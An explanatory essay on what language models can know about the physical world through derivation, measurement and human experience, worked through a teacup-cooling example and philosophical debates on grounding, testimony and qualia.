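# What language models can judge about the physical world: theory, measurement and human experience

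## Three sources of knowledge about the physical world, and what a language model has of each

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Most current models also take in images, use software tools and receive further training that rewards correct answers. People ask them about physical things every day, such as the load a shelf will bear or the yield of a chemical reaction. Some answers can be reasoned out from physical law, some depend on a number that has to be measured, and others concern how something feels, looks or tastes to a person. Philosophers have long argued over how much reasoning alone can establish about such matters, and since the early 2020s researchers have also been able to test this by giving models physical questions and checking the answers.

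Derivation means reaching a claim by reasoning from accepted laws and stated conditions. Measurement means finding a value from the world's effect on an instrument or an observer. JCGM's *2.1 measurement*, an entry in an international committee's vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines measurement as obtaining by experiment values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. A note to the entry allows the process to include models and theoretical calculations, so a measurement may involve a good deal of derivation, but it must still use a calibrated measuring system. Human experience is what a person feels, sees or tastes, and other people learn of it mostly from that person's reports.

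All three come into a very small question: will this cup of tea be pleasant to drink in 15 minutes?

### The law and the constant

Newton's law of cooling states that a warm object loses temperature at a rate proportional to the gap between it and its surroundings. Solving that equation gives the temperature at any later time:

T(t) = Ta + (T0 − Ta)e^(−kt)

Here T(t) is the temperature of the tea after t minutes, T0 is its starting temperature, and Ta is the temperature of the surrounding air, assumed constant. e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The cooling constant k, measured per minute, sets how fast the gap between the tea and air temperatures closes. Suppose the tea starts at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, a gap of 70 degrees. If k is 0.03 per minute, then after 15 minutes kt is 0.45, the gap has shrunk to 64% of its original size, and the tea is at 64.6 °C. If k is 0.05 per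 minute, the tea is at 53.1 °C after the same 15 minutes.

A language model, like anyone who has the law and the four numbers, can work this out without going near the cup. The weak point is k, which combines every route by which heat leaves this particular cup and whose value the law does not fix. In *Measurement of the Newton's cooling law time-constant by Arduino*, Casaburo (2021) described how a school class can find it. He heated 99 g of water to about 76 °C and put in a cheap digital sensor wired to a hobbyist circuit board, which recorded the temperature as the water cooled. When the law holds, the logarithm of the ratio of the remaining gap to the starting gap falls along a straight line, and the steepness of the line is k. Casaburo's cup gave about 0.058 per minute. University of Florida's *Cooling of a Cup of Coffee* reports a fitted value of 0.045 for a different cup of water and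 warns that k changes with the cup. With those two values, the example tea would be at 49 °C and 55 °C respectively.

University of Waterloo's *Understanding heat flow from a coffee cup* calculated k from the thickness of the cup's wall and the properties of its material, assuming that heat leaves only by conduction through the cup. The result was 0.1125 per minute, but the real cup cooled much more slowly. The calculation had put the outside of the cup at room temperature, when it is actually warmer, which slows the flow of heat. A better model of the cup would correct the calculation, but measurement was needed to discover the error.

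Language models have the same difficulty. In March 2026 the blogger dynomight, in *LLMs predict my coffee*, asked several models for an equation giving the temperature of 227 g of boiling water poured into a ceramic mug of known weight, in still air at 20 °C. The six that answered all used some version of Newton's exponential decay, and four added a second, faster term for the heat that the cold mug absorbs in the first minutes. But their constants differed. The slow rate, for heat passing from the mug to the air, ranged from 0.017 to 0.042 per minute, and at 15 minutes the six equations give temperatures from 48 °C to 61 °C. The prompt did not include the shape of the mug or the humidity of the room, so the models could not have determined the constants precisely by reasoning alone.

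One temperature reading would narrow the range considerably. In the tea example, five minutes after pouring, the cup with k = 0.03 is at 80.2 °C and the cup with k = 0.05 is at 74.5 °C. Casaburo's sensor is accurate to half a degree at these temperatures, so its reading would easily distinguish the two cups. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a scheme by the philosopher Brian Ellis that counts finding the constant in a physical law as a kind of measurement in its own right, whether the constant is universal, like the strength of gravity, or local, like the density of one liquid. Finding k for one teacup would be a measurement of the local kind.

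### Why the law itself rests on measurement

Measurement contributed to Newton's law of cooling itself, as well as to the value of k. Newton arrived at the law in 1701 while trying to build a temperature scale. He heated a piece of iron red-hot, set it in the wind and noted when samples of metal on it solidified. Winterton (1999) points out that Newton never wrote the law as an equation, and that he stated it for a hot object with air blowing past. A cup standing in still air is therefore outside the conditions of the original experiment. Maruyama and Moriya (2021), in *Newton's Law of Cooling*, used a wind tunnel to reproduce his results.

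*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) lists several conditions for the modern textbook form: the object has one uniform temperature, the surroundings stay constant, and the object does not warm them. Radiation also limits the law, because the heat an object radiates is not proportional to the temperature gap. Vollmer's *Newton's law of cooling revisited* (2009) found that the exponential curve mostly holds below a certain gap, which depends on the experimental conditions, and fails appreciably above it. Hot drinks also lose heat through evaporation, which HyperPhysics' *Cooling Coffee* calls a potent cooling mechanism, strongest while the drink is hottest.

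How much these departures matter for a hot drink depends on how long it has been cooling. *A New Perspective on Newton's Law of Cooling* (2018) compares measurements of 300 ml of water, cooling from 100 °C, with the classical law. At 5 minutes the water was at 81 °C and the law gave 84.6 °C. The two were closer at 15 minutes, at 61 °C and 62.4 °C, and only half a degree apart at 20 minutes. At 35 minutes the water was at 45 °C and the law gave 39.1 °C, an error of nearly six degrees. The law is therefore accurate enough at 15 minutes but doubtful at 35, which the equation alone could not have shown. The measurements behind a derivation's premises both support it and limit how far it can be trusted. A model that applies the law to tea relies on those measurements too, whether or not it mentions them.

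### What "pleasant" adds

Even a perfect forecast of the coffee's temperature would not settle whether it is pleasant to drink. *Impact of beverage temperature on consumer preferences for black coffee* (Ristenpart, Cotter and Guinard, 2022) analysed 3,186 tastings by 118 people, who drank black coffee at 56 to 71 °C and rated each cup on a five-point scale from "much too cold" to "much too hot", with "just about right" in the middle. Acceptance was highest between 58 and 66 °C.

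If tea drinkers resemble these coffee drinkers, the cup with k = 0.03 will be pleasant after 15 minutes, at 64.6 °C, and the cup with k = 0.05 will be too cool. The first cup is in the favoured temperature range from about 14 to 20 minutes after pouring, and the second from about 8 to 12. These periods do not overlap, so the answer depends on k, which can only be found by measurement.

Whether a hot drink is pleasant also depends on who is drinking it. Even within the favoured range, only around two thirds of the ratings were "just about right". In *What Temperature of Coffee Exceeds the Pain Threshold?*, Dirler, Winkler and Lachenmeier (2018) had 87 people in Germany warm their own coffee step by step. Their preferred temperatures ranged from 55 to 70 °C, with a mean of 63 °C. In *Tea drinking habits and oesophageal cancer in a high risk area*, Islami, Pourshams and colleagues (2009) studied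 48,582 people in Golestan, a province of northern Iran, and found that about 61% drank their tea at 60 °C or above. The British studies they cite found average preferences of 56 to 60 °C. Tea at 64.6 °C would therefore be ordinary in Golestan but rather hot for the average British drinker.

Preferred temperature also depends on how researchers measure it. Ristenpart and colleagues review earlier work on coffee in which people preferred 72 °C when they ranked ready-made samples and about 60 °C when they mixed hot and cold coffee to their own taste. One suggested explanation is that the people mixing their own wanted a drink they could take in whole mouthfuls, while the others were judging small sips. "Pleasant" is therefore less definite than "64.6 °C", and if a model gives a single preferred temperature, its answer rests on an unstated choice of population and way of drinking.

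### Two roles of human experience

People play two roles in these studies, and arguments about what machines can know often confuse the two. Sometimes a person serves as a measuring instrument. One reference point on Newton's temperature scale of 1701 was the hottest bath in which a person can hold a hand still for some time, which makes the person a rough thermometer. In Golestan, Islami and colleagues asked participants whether they drank their tea warm, lukewarm, hot or very hot, then compared the answers with readings from a digital thermometer. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. For claims about the temperature of the tea, a sensor can replace the person and is more accurate.

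In other cases, the claim is about the experience itself. In the California session, a research assistant sat in the tasting room and put a thermometer in the same coffee that the participants were drinking and judging. No thermometer, however accurate, could have produced those judgments. Once researchers have matched temperatures to judgments, a café can set its machines with a thermometer instead of a tasting panel, because the earlier reports make it possible to predict from the temperature what people will report.

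A sensible calculation from physiology can still be wrong about what people feel, and asking them can reveal the error. Dirler and colleagues estimated from the thermal properties of skin and water that a drink at about 57 °C heats the tongue to around 48 °C, which is roughly where pain begins. By that estimate, coffee at 63 °C should hurt, but their participants on average liked it best at that temperature and called it too hot only from about 66 °C. A sip probably does not stay in the mouth long enough for the pain signal to build up.

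Reports have their own weaknesses as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people rate something from 1 to 7, the difference between 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 6 and 7, and that theorists still disagree over whether psychological attributes can be measured at all. But no instrument measures how pleasant a drink is better than the drinker's own report.

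### What training gives a model

A language model gets most of its physics from text. *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (2025) describes the basic process. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and a network learns to predict how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens before it. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to improve later predictions. After this has been repeated over an enormous quantity of writing, the network can continue a physics derivation, a table of constants or a review of a teahouse. Later stages of training reward answers that human raters prefer, or that pass an automatic check, such as a mathematical result that matches the known solution.

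The knowledge a model gains in this way about k, or about how people like their tea, is testimony, meaning that it comes from what others have said or written. One person measured a cup of tea with a sensor, another drank one, and the model learned from what they wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes that people also owe much of what they know of history, science and one another to testimony, and most readers who trust Newton's law of cooling have never tested it. An older version of the entry adds that testimony depends on more basic sources such as perception and memory, which do not depend on it in turn. Testimony about tea therefore has to start with someone who measured it or tasted it.

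A model can still derive things that no one has stated. From the law of cooling and typical values of k, both known to it through testimony, it can forecast the temperature of a cup that no one has described. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how closely that cup matches the ones in the literature, because a published k applies to a particular volume of water, vessel and room. In the *hot mug challenge*, a home experiment from NPL, the British measurement institute, people can test how much difference the container and a lid make.

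### Models that do more than read

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports a common explanation of why models make mistakes that people avoid, which is that people develop through action in the physical and social world, while models "learn passively from text alone". That was roughly true of the first stage of training for the early models, but it no longer describes the systems that people use.

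Current models accept images, and a camera is an instrument. A photograph of the cup shows its shape and whether it has a lid, and a photograph of a thermometer's display gives the cup's temperature at that moment, which no text in the training data could contain. Many models also search the web, which gives them more testimony, some of it more recent. A model that runs code can solve a cooling equation that includes evaporation and radiation, which would be too long to work through reliably in words, but the result is still a derivation and is no more accurate than its constants.

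Some models go further and operate laboratory equipment. Measuring the tea's temperature would require only a circuit board like Casaburo's, which comes in kits for 50 or 60 euros, and a temperature sensor bought separately. A model connected to them could read the temperature at five minutes, calculate k and forecast the temperature at 15 minutes, without a person judging how hot the tea is. A person or robot would still have to put the sensor in the cup. To find out whether the tea is pleasant, the model could ask the drinker, and the reply would again be testimony, this time from the person whose experience is in question.

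A sensor reading also bears on grounding, the connection between a symbol or an internal state and the thing it stands for. When a model receives a number from a probe in the tea, a physical chain connects the tea to the number. When the model produces "90 °C" because of what it learned from text, the chain runs through many writers and their thermometers, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for grounding.

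## The argument that text alone gives no contact with the world

The objection that a model trained on text has no contact with the world may mean any of three things. The first is that the model's words do not refer to anything, so that "copper" in its output is not about copper. The second is that its statements, even the true ones, lack justification and so are not knowledge. The third is that it cannot check what it states. These objections are easy to confuse, but the third can hold when the first two do not. For example, a patient whose doctor reports a low iron level can talk about iron and has good reason to believe the report, but has no means of testing the blood.

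A sensor would also affect the three complaints differently. A thermometer would greatly help a model check a temperature, but it would help much less in settling whether the word "temperature" means anything in the model's output.

### Whether the words refer to anything

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that symbols cannot get their meaning from other symbols alone. His best-known example, retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), is a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds it defined by another string, which is defined by more strings. However long the search goes on, it never leads to a dog or a river. Harnad concluded that a program that handles symbols purely by their shape is in the same position.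 People can read its output as being about dogs, but then the meaning comes from the readers.

Harnad was writing about the rule-based programs of his day, and he thought the problem could be solved, in part by giving a system sensors such as a camera. The system could then tie its basic symbols to sensory representations, including internal records of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors, and build its other symbols from the basic ones.

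Thirty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at noticing which signals tend to follow others. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering the islanders itself. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and has learned only how the signal for "coconut" relates to other signals.

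Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail in practice too, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The prediction was poor, but the argument about meaning does not depend on it, because an octopus that answered perfectly would still have encountered only signals.

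Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, reply with externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history outside the speaker's head. Suppose that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, when in fact Kurt Gödel did. If Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he is wrong about Peano. He must therefore be referring to Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would not refer to anyone, because it lacks the chain of earlier speakers and writers that connects Luke's word to Peano.

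The same holds for physical things. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a person who cannot tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. The person is wrong about the tree, because their word "beech" still refers to what experts call beeches. If externalism is right, the octopus argument's premise that the input is bare shapes is false, because the strings in a model's training text have histories that lead back to coconuts, whether or not the model has any access to those histories.

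How far this helps a language model depends on whether it belongs to the community whose words it uses. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards thinking it does, since models converse in fairly ordinary ways, but they leave the question open. They end with the example of Izzy, a person isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, who somehow learns to converse through it. Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. But a critic could say the example is persuasive because Izzy is human and also writes "Get me out of here!"

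Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes an internal state of a brain or a network be about something, without appealing to a speech community. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version, 2026) sets two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and a process such as evolution or training must have selected the state for carrying that information. The second condition is needed because many things carry information without representing anything, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. It also allows for error, which smoke is incapable of, because a state selected to track something can fail to do so.

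Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the causal chain with enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, but their thoughts still refer to it because they learned of it from others. A language model is one more link in that chain. As their example of selection, they use the stage of training in which human raters score a model's answers, partly for truthfulness. Internal states that help the model give accurate answers survive this training because they track how things are.

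That last step is the weakest, because raters can only reward what looks true to them. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes the result of such training as a model of which words are both likely to follow and likely to win the raters' approval. Where raters cannot tell a correct boiling point from a plausible wrong one, training selects for plausibility. Rewards based on a measured result would tie the selection to the world more firmly. There is still no agreement that the account succeeds. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) accepts that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but regards the problem as unsolved.

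Coelho Mollo and Millière give cameras and robot bodies less importance than Harnad did. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far more information about the world than a text-trained model, but it too would learn from records of other people's encounters with the world. They treat the difference as one of degree. A picture inside a machine is another internal state, so something still has to make it represent a dog.

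In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière singled out newer robot models that learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that work. A sensor therefore matters for reference if the system's training depended on using it well. Connecting a thermometer to a finished model would improve its answers but have little effect on what its words refer to.

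### Whether the outputs mean anything at all

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject both replies in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean the equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true. Yet most people would judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, arguing that any string of sounds could mean endlessly many things and that speakers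 fix one meaning by intending to follow a particular set of conventions. These intentions can be implicit, as a child's are. It is enough that a thought about the animal leads the speaker to say "bat".

The argument begins with how text enters the network. Text is split into tokens for efficiency, and these tokens need not match units of meaning. The word "bat" gets the same numerical code whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. Training then rewards the model for predicting tokens, which is different from wanting to tell someone something.

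The point about encoding is weaker than it looks, because the network starts with the same code for every "bat" but then adjusts it to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues (2019) on BERT, an early language model. In that work, the internal vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. A model can therefore distinguish the two senses of "bat", but it is harder to say whether it can also *mean* one of them.

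Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw on Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. He held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some very light intention of this sort may be necessary and leave open whether a model can have it. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as an intention, which tests of physical knowledge cannot settle.

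Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. They argue that a model trained on its writing could end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the meanings make no difference to the model. That is a demanding assumption for language about the physical world. People write that a pond froze mostly when the weather has been cold, so what the words mean affects which sentences appear together. If "froze" meant "boiled", the texts could stay the same only if much of the other vocabulary changed meaning to match.

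Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs can be useful. Readers give the text what the two call ersatz meaning, by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly can learn from the reply that bats do, although on their view the reply is not testimony, because the chatbot has asserted nothing. Likewise, a temperature forecast is right or wrong once a person has read it, and the reader can check it against a thermometer whether or not the model meant anything by it. The dispute over meaning therefore does not settle which physical questions a model can answer.

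### Whether a true answer counts as knowledge

Even if a model's words refer and its statement is true, the statement might still be a lucky guess. The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that go beyond lucky true belief. *Animal knowledge* requires only that the belief come from a reliable ability, such as recognising a neighbour by their footsteps without knowing how. *Reflective knowledge* also requires some understanding of why the belief deserves trust.

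Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, uses a similar distinction to argue that models have reliability without reflection. A model can reliably pass on information, but people established the grounds for it beforehand, and the model has no access to those grounds as reasons. Hila is mainly concerned that if users accept reliable answers without understanding them, fewer people will be able to say why the answers are right.

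People also take most of their science on testimony, so they do not meet a strict version of this standard either. Hila allows that people who lack the grounds for a claim can still hold it responsibly if they consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. A model answering from memory does little of this, but a model with a search tool can compare a handbook with a forum post and prefer the handbook. The model learned that preference only from text, but most people learned it that way too.

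Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, go further and deny that knowledge needs direct contact with its subject. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who counts any piece of knowledge as evidence if a successful inference starts from it. Johannes Kepler worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations that the planets travel in ellipses, and Isaac Newton used Kepler's laws to infer the force that holds them in orbit. On Bird's account, Kepler's laws were evidence for Newton even though nobody had seen an ellipse in the sky. Bird also remarks that he still knows the melting point of lead, 327.5 °C, though he no longer remembers learning it.

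Gomes and Shyam then ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs from a person's access to viruses or quarks, which nobody perceives unaided. They grant that their argument covers only facts that sentences can express, not skills such as riding a bicycle. Within that limit, they make a good case that indirect access can be enough. But the comparison with quarks overlooks that physicists have detectors that respond to particles, and can run a detector again if they doubt a result, whereas the octopus has only what the islanders happened to send.

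Kelly argues in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* that training preserves what recurs across many texts, such as the form of a citation, but loses the link between a claim and the particular experiment behind it, because that link does not recur. A model can write "Smith (2019)" in a suitable place but, unlike a scholar who has read Smith, has no path back to what Smith found. On this account, a larger model becomes more accurate, but its accuracy never amounts to having evidence, because the process that generates its answers does not go through the evidence.

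This is probably too strong as a claim about all such systems. When hundreds of texts discuss the result of a famous experiment, the connection between the two recurs as well, and models can often report it correctly. They are more likely to get an obscure measurement wrong. Kelly's point about the process is stronger, because a model that correctly reports a result from memory still hasn't checked the source. Bird is in the same position when he recalls the melting point of lead, except that he could look it up in a handbook.

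Many models can search for information. Kelly accepts that a search component changes the situation and calls it a separate mechanism for tracking the world. A thermometer would also count as one, because anyone could trace a reported reading back to the probe. A model working from memory alone lacks access to ground truth, meaning the facts someone could check an answer against.

### Whether a model can check what it states

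Shanahan argues that a system has beliefs about the shared world only if it can revise them appropriately in response to evidence from that world. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob answers that he thinks it is Burundi. A simple question-answering program gives her the same answer. Bob's answer expresses a belief because he could check it by looking at a map, asking someone who knows or going there, and would change his mind if he turned out to be wrong. The program could do none of these things. It contains the fact about Burundi, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks that an encyclopedia has beliefs.

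Shanahan distinguished the language model from the larger system around it, and his argument applies with full force only to the model alone. He allowed that talk of belief would be more compelling for a system that regularly consulted a trustworthy website and corrected itself, though he still thought such a system very unlike a person. Systems that look things up have since become common. When one of them receives a new reading and changes its forecast, it has revised an answer on evidence, even if its weights stay the same and the change lasts only for that conversation. This is enough for checking a temperature, though it may fall short of belief in Shanahan's full sense.

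Shanahan did not extend the objection to reasoning, because logic works the same way whatever its subject. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can infer this without having encountered Gilfred. Lack of contact with the world is therefore not a reason to distrust a model's derivations. Shanahan did doubt in 2022 that one could trust a model's multi-step arguments, since the model might only be producing text that looks like a valid argument. Proof-checking software resolves this doubt for formal proofs because it accepts only valid steps, whoever or whatever wrote them, but it does not establish that the premises are true of a particular object.

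A sensor gives a system contact with the world only if the system's answers depend on what the sensor detects. Shanahan gives the example of a model that labels a photograph as showing a dog when it has reacted to the kennel. The label is often right because dogs and kennels tend to appear together, but it will be wrong when the kennel is empty. A tester can expose this error by changing one thing at a time, for example by removing the dog but keeping the kennel, and checking whether the label changes. A temperature probe is less open to this error than an image because its output has one main cause, but a model could still ignore the reading and repeat a typical value from its training.

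He also discussed SayCan, a robot system in which a language model proposed actions, such as fetching a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge whether each action was possible at that moment. The language model had no information about whether a sponge was present, but the combined system took this into account. For claims about the physical world, it therefore matters whether the whole system can check them, even though its language model may have no more contact with the world than it would on its own.

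### How much a reasoner could infer from very little

A very strong reasoner might need few checks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, made the best-known case for this in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*. He imagined a civilisation of unusually clever people who receive pictures from outside their universe, years apart, as patterns in the brightness of stars. They spend the long gaps between pictures thinking hard about every detail, so they learn a great deal about the senders' physics from very little data. Yudkowsky argued that human scientists extract only a small part of the information in what they observe. He claimed that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

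Underdetermination limits what such a reasoner could conclude. A theory is underdetermined when the available data fit its rivals equally well. The apple shows how this happens. Suppose that it falls with constant acceleration g, that the camera takes a picture every Δt seconds, and that one metre in the scene covers s pixels. If x1, x2 and x3 are the apple's positions in three successive pictures, in pixels, then

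x3 − 2x2 + x1 = s g (Δt)²

The pictures give only one number, the left-hand side of the equation, which is not enough to determine the three unknowns on the right. On Earth, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, an apple released from rest and filmed every 0.1 seconds falls 4.9 cm by the second picture and 19.6 cm by the third. On the Moon, where g is 1.62, an apple filmed every 0.246 seconds would appear in the same places, so the positions alone cannot show whether the apple fell on Earth or on the Moon.

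The three pictures leave the law of motion as uncertain as the constant. Constant acceleration gives a smooth curve through the three points, but infinitely many other smooth curves also pass through them. Adding any nonzero multiple of (t − t1)(t − t2)(t − t3) to the curve changes the position between and after the pictures, but not at t1, t2 and t3, when the camera took them.

A real image would contain more than the position of one apple. Shadows, grass and the apple's size carry information, and a reasoner that knew how large apples usually are could estimate the scale, but it would have learned their usual size from other observations. It could also prefer the simplest theory that fits, and Yudkowsky relied on the idea that the laws of physics are not very complicated in absolute terms. Ranking theories by simplicity is sensible, but as Yudkowsky allowed, it would put Newton's theory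 ahead of Einstein's. That order is wrong, and the apple would give no reason to change it, because over a fall of one metre the two theories' predictions differ by less than a billionth of a metre, while one webcam pixel might cover a millimetre.

Astronomers met the same difficulty with better data. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving quite as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than the theory allowed. He again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, replaced Newton's theory and explained the excess, which is about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree). Le Verrier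 reasoned the same way both times, and only observation could show that he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

This history also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. The figure for Mercury was in print for decades before anyone explained it, and Kepler found his laws in Brahe's records. A language model starts with far more than three frames of an apple, because its training text includes the results of centuries of measurement. Even if those results fit more than one law, a strong reasoner can still find a law in them that the people who recorded them missed.

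A reasoner with only text cannot work out a fact that could have been otherwise unless some record contains it. Some of these facts are constants of nature. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137, and no accepted theory explains why. A model knows the value from people's reports of it. If someone proposed a theory that yielded the number, its agreement with the measurement would be the main reason to take the theory seriously. Other facts are local, like the cooling constant of one cup of tea. A better reasoner with the same text would only be better at stating the range of possible answers.

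Sensors can supply the missing facts, but their readings can be ambiguous. An unexpectedly low reading might mean that the tea has cooled faster than the law predicts, or that the probe has slipped out of the cup. A model that receives only a fixed stream of readings may be unable to tell which. If it can also request a second probe, it has a way to find out. In the apple example, a clock and a ruler would be enough to tell whether the apple is on the Earth or the Moon.

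## The argument that some knowledge requires having the experience

A model connected to a thermometer can measure the temperature of a cup of tea, but many people would say that it still does not know what hot tea feels like. On this view, some knowledge comes only from having an experience, so neither text nor instruments can supply it. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether models have any experience at all, but the argument assumes only that they lack human bodily experience, which is clear because they do not have human bodies.

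A related argument concerns skill. An experienced physicist may get an unreliable apparatus to work without being able to explain how, while someone who has only read about it may fail.

### Nagel's bat

Most bats navigate by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* that a zoologist could study this sonar however closely and still not know how the world seems to the bat.

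Thomas Nagel defined a creature as having conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. He argued that facts about what this is like belong to a point of view, and that only a creature similar enough to adopt that point of view can fully understand them. But physics and biology advance by describing things in ways that depend less and less on anyone's particular senses. A physical description of a bat, however complete, therefore seems to leave out what echolocation is like for the bat. Imagination doesn't supply this knowledge either, because a person who pictures hanging upside down in an attic all day learns only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

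Nagel did not conclude that experience is something non-physical. He thought that nobody yet understood how it could be physical.

Nagel's argument allows that a reader with no human senses could understand the physical world. A Martian scientist who could not see would never share the human idea of lightning, but could still understand lightning as a physical event, because creatures can investigate its nature from many points of view. Nagel also thought that language could convey part of an experience. He proposed a new way of describing experiences to those who cannot have them, such as sight to a person blind from birth. Comparing red to the sound of a trumpet would be of little use, but the structure of an experience might be easier to convey. A blind reader can learn, for instance, that orange looks closer to red than to green. Nagel expected such descriptions to leave something out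 eventually.

### Mary and the colour red

C. D. Broad gave an earlier version of the argument in 1925, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but could not predict its smell unless he had smelled it or someone had told him. The last exception matters for language models because their training text contains many descriptions of how ammonia smells.

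Frank Jackson's version, from 1982, became the standard one. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky affects the retina and eventually leads a person to utter the words "the sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued as follows:

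1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. On her release, she gains information about human colour vision that she did not have before.
3. Therefore, some information is not physical.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* points out that the argument also assumes Mary could not have deduced what she learns from what she already knew. If she could have, her surprise would show only that she had not yet made the deduction.

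Most of the debate has been about the argument's conclusion, but its second step matters more to the question of what can be learned from text. Even if the world is entirely physical, Mary may have lacked something that no book could give her. The replies to Jackson differ on what that was.

### What Mary might have lacked

David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, held that Mary gains abilities but no information. She can now recognise red, imagine it and predict her own behaviour by imagining it. Lewis credited this reply to Laurence Nemirow, who had set it out in 1979. Lewis's own example was Vegemite, a yeast spread. People who have tasted it can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream, and no lesson in chemistry or physiology would give that ability to someone who hasn't.

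Lewis illustrated the point with an imaginary machine. One part is a data bank that stores what people tell it, reasons with that information and answers questions. The other recognises patterns by making a template of each pattern it meets and comparing later ones with the template. Such a machine need not be able to make a template from a description alone. Given a full description of an unfamiliar pattern, it would have the information but not in a form it could use to recognise the pattern.

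A language model trained only on text closely resembles the data bank. If Lewis was right, it could in principle know every fact about the taste of Vegemite and lack only the ability to recognise or imagine it. This would handicap the model on questions that people answer by imagining the experience, like the one about the second helping. It would have to find the answer another way, such as from reports by people who have eaten the ice cream.

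Many philosophers doubt that abilities are all Mary gains. Brian Loar pointed out that she can use her new knowledge in reasoning, by thinking that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*. This makes her knowledge look like knowledge of a fact. Earl Conee described Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between ones she has seen. Once she is told that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, she is able to imagine it, but until she does so, she does not know what seeing cherry red is like.

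Martha's case also suggests that words can extend a person's experience. Lewis never tasted Vegemite, but *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that he had some knowledge of the taste, because such knowledge can be more or less exact. But Lewis had presumably tasted salt and yeast. A description of Vegemite helps readers who have tasted something similar, which a language model has not.

Philosophers who think that the world is entirely physical most often reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. An absent-minded historian may know everything about American Independence Day, including its date, and still be startled to realise that it is today. Similarly, Mary already knew all the facts about seeing red, but she could think of them only in scientific terms. She gains a new concept of the experience by having it. On this account, a reader of text could know every fact about colour,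 but only through descriptions. Critics such as David Chalmers answer that any concept that could explain what Mary gains may itself involve something non-physical.

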